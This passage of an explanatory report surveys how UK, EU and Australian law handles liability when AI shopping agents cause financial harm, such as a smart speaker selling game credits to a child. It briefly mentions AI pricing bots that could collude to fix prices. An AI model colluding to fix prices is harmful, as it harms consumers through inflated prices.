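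More specific British rules may take years. In January, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, began reviewing AI's long-term effects on retail finance. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* predicted that the authority would issue policy statements in 2027 or 2028. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the question of whether a central body should require agents to have an identity. This would help a bank recognise the speaker's software, but not the child giving it instructions.

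The European Union has updated its product-liability law to cover software, and member states must apply the new rules from December 9, 2026. The rules allow compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as an unwanted $60 charge, so they would not help Ana. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

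Australia has also decided against a major rewrite of its consumer law. The Australian Treasury (2025) concluded that the law is generally well suited to AI products and that its liability provisions remain appropriate, although it found uncertainty over whether some AI products are goods or services. The country's consumer regulator has noted that companies may dispute their liability for what their agents do, according to *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*. The regulator was discussing price-fixing software, but a platform could try the same defence when its smart speaker sells game credits to a nine-year-old.
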